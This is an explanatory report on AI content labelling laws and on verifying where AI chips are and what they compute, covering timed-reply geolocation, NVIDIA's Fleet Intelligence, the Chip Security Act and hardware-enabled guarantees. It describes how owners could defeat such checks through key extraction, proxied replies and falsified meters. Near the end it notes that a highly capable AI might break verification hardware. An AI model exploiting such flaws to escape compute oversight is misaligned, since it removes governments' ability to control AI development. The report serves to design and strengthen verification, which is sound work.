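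Companies can make labels harder to lose by adding an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that survives many edits. If the watermark contains an identifier, a validator can use it to find the original record in a database, even if somebody has removed that record from the file. Young and colleagues recommend this combination but expect skilled attackers to defeat it. Help Net Security reports that Apple planned to support SynthID, Google's watermark, later in 2026.

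### What the labelling laws require

The EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both require labels on generated media. California amended its law in 2025 with AB 853, which postponed the first duties and added new ones for online platforms and camera makers.

| Law | Applies from | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated |
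| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Embed a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool |
| The same, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file, and do not knowingly strip them |
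| The same, as amended | 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and other recording devices | Include a hidden disclosure by default and give users a choice about it |

The EU dates are from the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply, so the current text may set a later deadline for them.

Neither law mentions HSMs, TEEs or assurance levels. The EU requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. California requires a hidden disclosure that names the provider and the system, gives the time of creation and includes a unique identifier. The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible. An ordinary C2PA record can hold all of this information, but it is easy to delete, so a provider that relies on the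 record alone takes a legal risk.

The EU's duty also covers text, which is the hardest medium to mark. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats every known text watermark and short passages are difficult to check.

### The people behind the camera

The human rights group WITNESS, which helps people film abuses, has long warned that provenance records could expose the person who made a recording. A signed time and place make a video of soldiers beating a prisoner more persuasive, but can also lead the soldiers' commanders to the window it was filmed from. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) reports that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes risks to privacy and free expression.

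Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned pictures as signed ones become common. They cite WITNESS on the danger to people who document atrocities with old phones or without an internet connection, whose genuine footage might become easier to dismiss.

Google and Apple differ in how they keep pictures from being traced to one phone. Google gives every picture its own certificate and says that not even Google can link two of them. But if a hacked Pixel has signed one forgery, nobody can use its certificate to find the phone's other forgeries. Apple puts no public identifier in the image either, but it keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, so it can revoke everything from a suspect sensor. The service that holds this record cannot see the pictures, but a government that obtained the record could still match several published images to one phone.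 An activist who uses Reference mode therefore depends on Apple to keep the record secret.

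## Proving to a regulator or another state what AI chips did

An inspector who checks another state's AI chips faces a much more capable forger than an insurer who checks a signed photograph of a patient's wound. The insurer can usually accept the photograph because few patients could break into a phone to fake it. A state owns its chips, can keep them in a locked room for years, and can pay a laboratory to attack them. Intel and AMD don't promise any defence against an owner who opens the machine, so evidence that satisfies a clinic may be of little use to the inspector.

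Suppose a cloud company in Singapore owns 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. The US government restricts exports of these chips to China and wants to know whether all 10,000 are still in Singapore. Suppose also that a treaty forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a foreign inspector has to check whether the company complied.

| What the inspector asks | Does today's attestation answer it? | What could help |
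|---|---|---|
| Where is this chip? | No, the signed report covers firmware and settings | Timed replies, which give a rough location |
| How many chips work together? | Only within one attested machine | Signed records of a chip's links, or hardware that limits them |
| Did a training run exceed the limit? | Only for a run that the owner chooses to attest | Signed counts of each chip's operations |
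| Which model was tested? | Yes, if the test ran in a TEE and the owner did not tamper with it | A test machine that the inspector chooses and guards |
| Are there chips that nobody declared? | No, and no change to attestation would help | Sales records and site visits |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip returns a reply that only the holder of its secret key could compute, and the landmark records the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way, so the chip is within 300 km:

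maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip between them would take at least 17 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight link. A computer in Singapore could forward the nonce to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, but the answer would come back too late to pass the check.

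A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables take detours, and network equipment adds delays. If a chip in Singapore takes 20 milliseconds to answer, the reply time shows only that it is within 3,000 km of the landmark, a circle that includes Shenzhen. Congestion always adds time, so the landmark can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes using several reference servers, which narrows the area further because the chip must be inside every server's circle.

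The measured delay also includes the chip's computing time, so a signature that takes 5 milliseconds to compute adds 750 km to the circle's radius. The chip and the landmark can avoid this by agreeing on a shared key beforehand, so that the timed reply is only a quick hash of the nonce and the key.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, assesses methods for export control that locate a chip by timing its replies to a landmark, a server at a known location. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account of the research. To prove that a chip is within that distance, the landmark must receive a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, so it has to be close to the chip.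 At that accuracy, a check could show that a chip is not in China, but it might not distinguish central Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour.

A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Singapore over the internet without moving them. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

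A smuggler can keep a chip offline. The regulator then learns that one of the 10,000 chips has stopped responding, but not whether it has failed, is in storage or has left the country. The company would have to present the chip for inspection. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key could hide the move by having a small computer in Singapore respond in place of a GPU working in Shenzhen.

### What NVIDIA offers

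NVIDIA already gives away software that does part of this job. In December 2025 it described an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that companies could install to monitor their GPUs. An agent program on each server sends data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent only reads data and cannot change the GPU's settings.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US. Operators can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which GPU generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

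EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's monitoring service estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction, the service also runs the company's usual remote attestation on each GPU, once a day or on demand. Attestation shows that a GPU is genuine, but NVIDIA's description of the signed evidence does not mention location. The service can run this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, though it also monitors older Hopper GPUs.

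The agent runs on a server that the operator controls, and its source code is public, so a dishonest operator could alter the data it sends. Fleet Intelligence should therefore catch careless smugglers and customers who resell chips without the operator's knowledge. If the operator is the smuggler, NVIDIA's visits to customers' sites after delivery are probably more useful.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly install the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He was more worried that the export rules would slow down honest customers who had already passed background checks.

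### NVIDIA's case against mandatory controls

In July 2025 China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA of building remote shut-off and tracking features into its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that such features exist and argues that no government should require them. It mainly argues that a control that can disable GPUs remotely creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile states would try to take over.

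NVIDIA compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 and for which the government would have held spare keys. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the spare keys undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the customer controls, but not a permanent mechanism in the hardware.

The comparison with the Clipper chip applies much better to a remote shut-off than to a location check. Answering a timed nonce reveals where a chip is, but it doesn't let anyone switch the chip off or read its data. NVIDIA has also changed its position since then, and its own tracking software will no longer be optional for many customers abroad.

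Lawmakers and the industry also disagreed about whether location checks were feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman. Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm this account, but its November announcement makes the industry group's position hard to maintain.

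### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill that prompted this dispute, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. Its supporters point to cases such as one from October 2026. According to El Español, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

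News reports describe the Chip Security Act inconsistently. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a House committee's description of the bill as requiring location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it does not force companies to adopt tracking technology or remote shut-off. The difference comes from how the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March defines a mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department could therefore choose timed replies, but audits alone would also satisfy the law.

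The department would have one year after enactment to impose the requirement, using only techniques feasible at enactment. It could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a company with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by writing rules that require inspections on random dates.

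The bill, introduced in May 2025, is not yet law. The House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, Bloomberg) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it. If that happens in December, the requirement should apply by the end of 2027.

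### Checking a limit on training

A treaty inspector has a harder job than an export regulator, because the inspector needs to know what the chips computed. Suppose each of the 10,000 GPUs can sign a running count of its operations and does 10¹⁵ useful ones per second. Together they do 10¹⁹ per second, so they would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁶.

If the signed counts add up to less than 10²⁶, these chips cannot have exceeded the limit. If they add up to more, the company may still have complied with the treaty, because 10,000 GPUs answering customers' questions for a year would easily exceed that total. The inspector then needs to know how many chips worked on one job.

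*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses having chips sign high-level measures of their activity and limiting the networking equipment that connects them. Training a large model requires its chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' requests needs much less traffic between machines. If the hardware allowed fast links only within groups of 72 GPUs, one group would need about 44 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken such a limit, so it would need revising as those methods improved.

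Neither measure helps with chips that the inspector doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that secret data centres look difficult to detect, and recommends tracking the chips instead. With tracking, a state that receives 12,000 GPUs and declares 10,000 has to explain the difference.

Model tests are easier to verify because the double-blind evaluations described earlier tie a score to a model without revealing the model. If the owner is hostile, the inspector should choose the machine and keep it under guard during the test. A valid result still gives no information about models the owner didn't submit.

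### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, would put a component inside the computer to act on an inspector's behalf. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the design and is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research funder.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design in which the maker seals each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor monitors every instruction and data transfer, and can prove facts about them without revealing the model or the data. It could count operations, limit the size of a dataset, check a model's architecture, or block work that breaks an agreed rule. A state could therefore show that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

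Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the supervisor a guarantee processor and the box a secure enclosure. They consider several ways to add them, including software and firmware changes, parts fitted to existing products, and circuits built into new chips. For one design, which puts an "interlock" in the data path, they consider repurposing the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to other machines. They also discuss encrypted cluster formation, which would let the hardware control which chips can work together.

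FlexHEG is still a concept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing two simpler measures in parallel. Offline licensing lets a chip work only while it holds a valid signed licence, which it can check without a network connection. A fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, like the groups of 72 above.

### Owners who attack their own chips

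A state could open an enclosure, extract the chip's key and sign false counts. The 2025 attacks on server memory needed only cheap equipment, and a state has far more to spend. But if every chip has its own key, forging evidence for 10,000 chips this way means opening 10,000 enclosures, which would leave traces on tamper-evident seals that an inspector could find. If the state has opened 100, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same sampling would also work for detecting missing chips. If a flaw exposed keys without anyone opening the enclosure, the seals would show no trace, so the inspector can't rely on them alone.

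Researchers at the AViD workshop also suggested power consumption as a separate check. Ten thousand GPUs at about a kilowatt each draw roughly 10 megawatts. If the company's signed counts show three months of idle chips while a meter outside the building recorded 10 megawatts around the clock, one of the two records is false. To deceive the inspector, the state would have to falsify the meter's readings as well as the chips' counts, which is harder if the inspector owns the meter.

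Closed firmware worries the inspected state as much as the inspector. Nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm everything its GPU firmware does, so a foreign government could reasonably suspect that the monitoring features also pass on secrets. A separate guarantee processor would help if its makers published the design, because both states could examine a small chip much more thoroughly than a whole GPU. Each state would still have to check that the chips in use matched the published design, for example by taking a few apart.

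Whether the fear of remote shut-off is justified depends on which control a government adopts. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would help locate diverted chips but not disable them. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, under which advanced processors would have to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever issues such licences can stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences. A treaty could require several states to sign each refusal, so that no single government could switch off another's data centres during a dispute.

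Many chips already in use have none of these features. A software or firmware update can add some functions, and Petrie and Aarne's retrofitted parts might cover others, but nobody can add a new circuit to a finished chip. For Hopper GPUs, inspectors would probably have to rely on purchase records, seals and visits until owners retire the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists the measures that need early research to be ready in time for a treaty.

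Dependence on one chip maker is harder to fix. NVIDIA controls both the root key and the reference values for its GPUs. China would be unlikely to accept NVIDIA's attestation as proof that American companies had kept a treaty, because the US government could compel NVIDIA to certify false evidence. The US would have the same doubts about a Chinese maker. If a guarantee processor made by a company in another country also signed the evidence, a forger would have to compromise both signers. Inspectors could also load their own state's key into each sealed enclosure during a visit, so that later reports carried a signature that did not depend on the chip maker.

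*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that verification may be very hard to protect against an adversary with highly capable AI. Such an AI might find flaws in a guarantee processor faster than its makers could fix them. Seals, meters and visits give an attacker less software to exploit, which is a reason to keep them even if the chips' own evidence improves.
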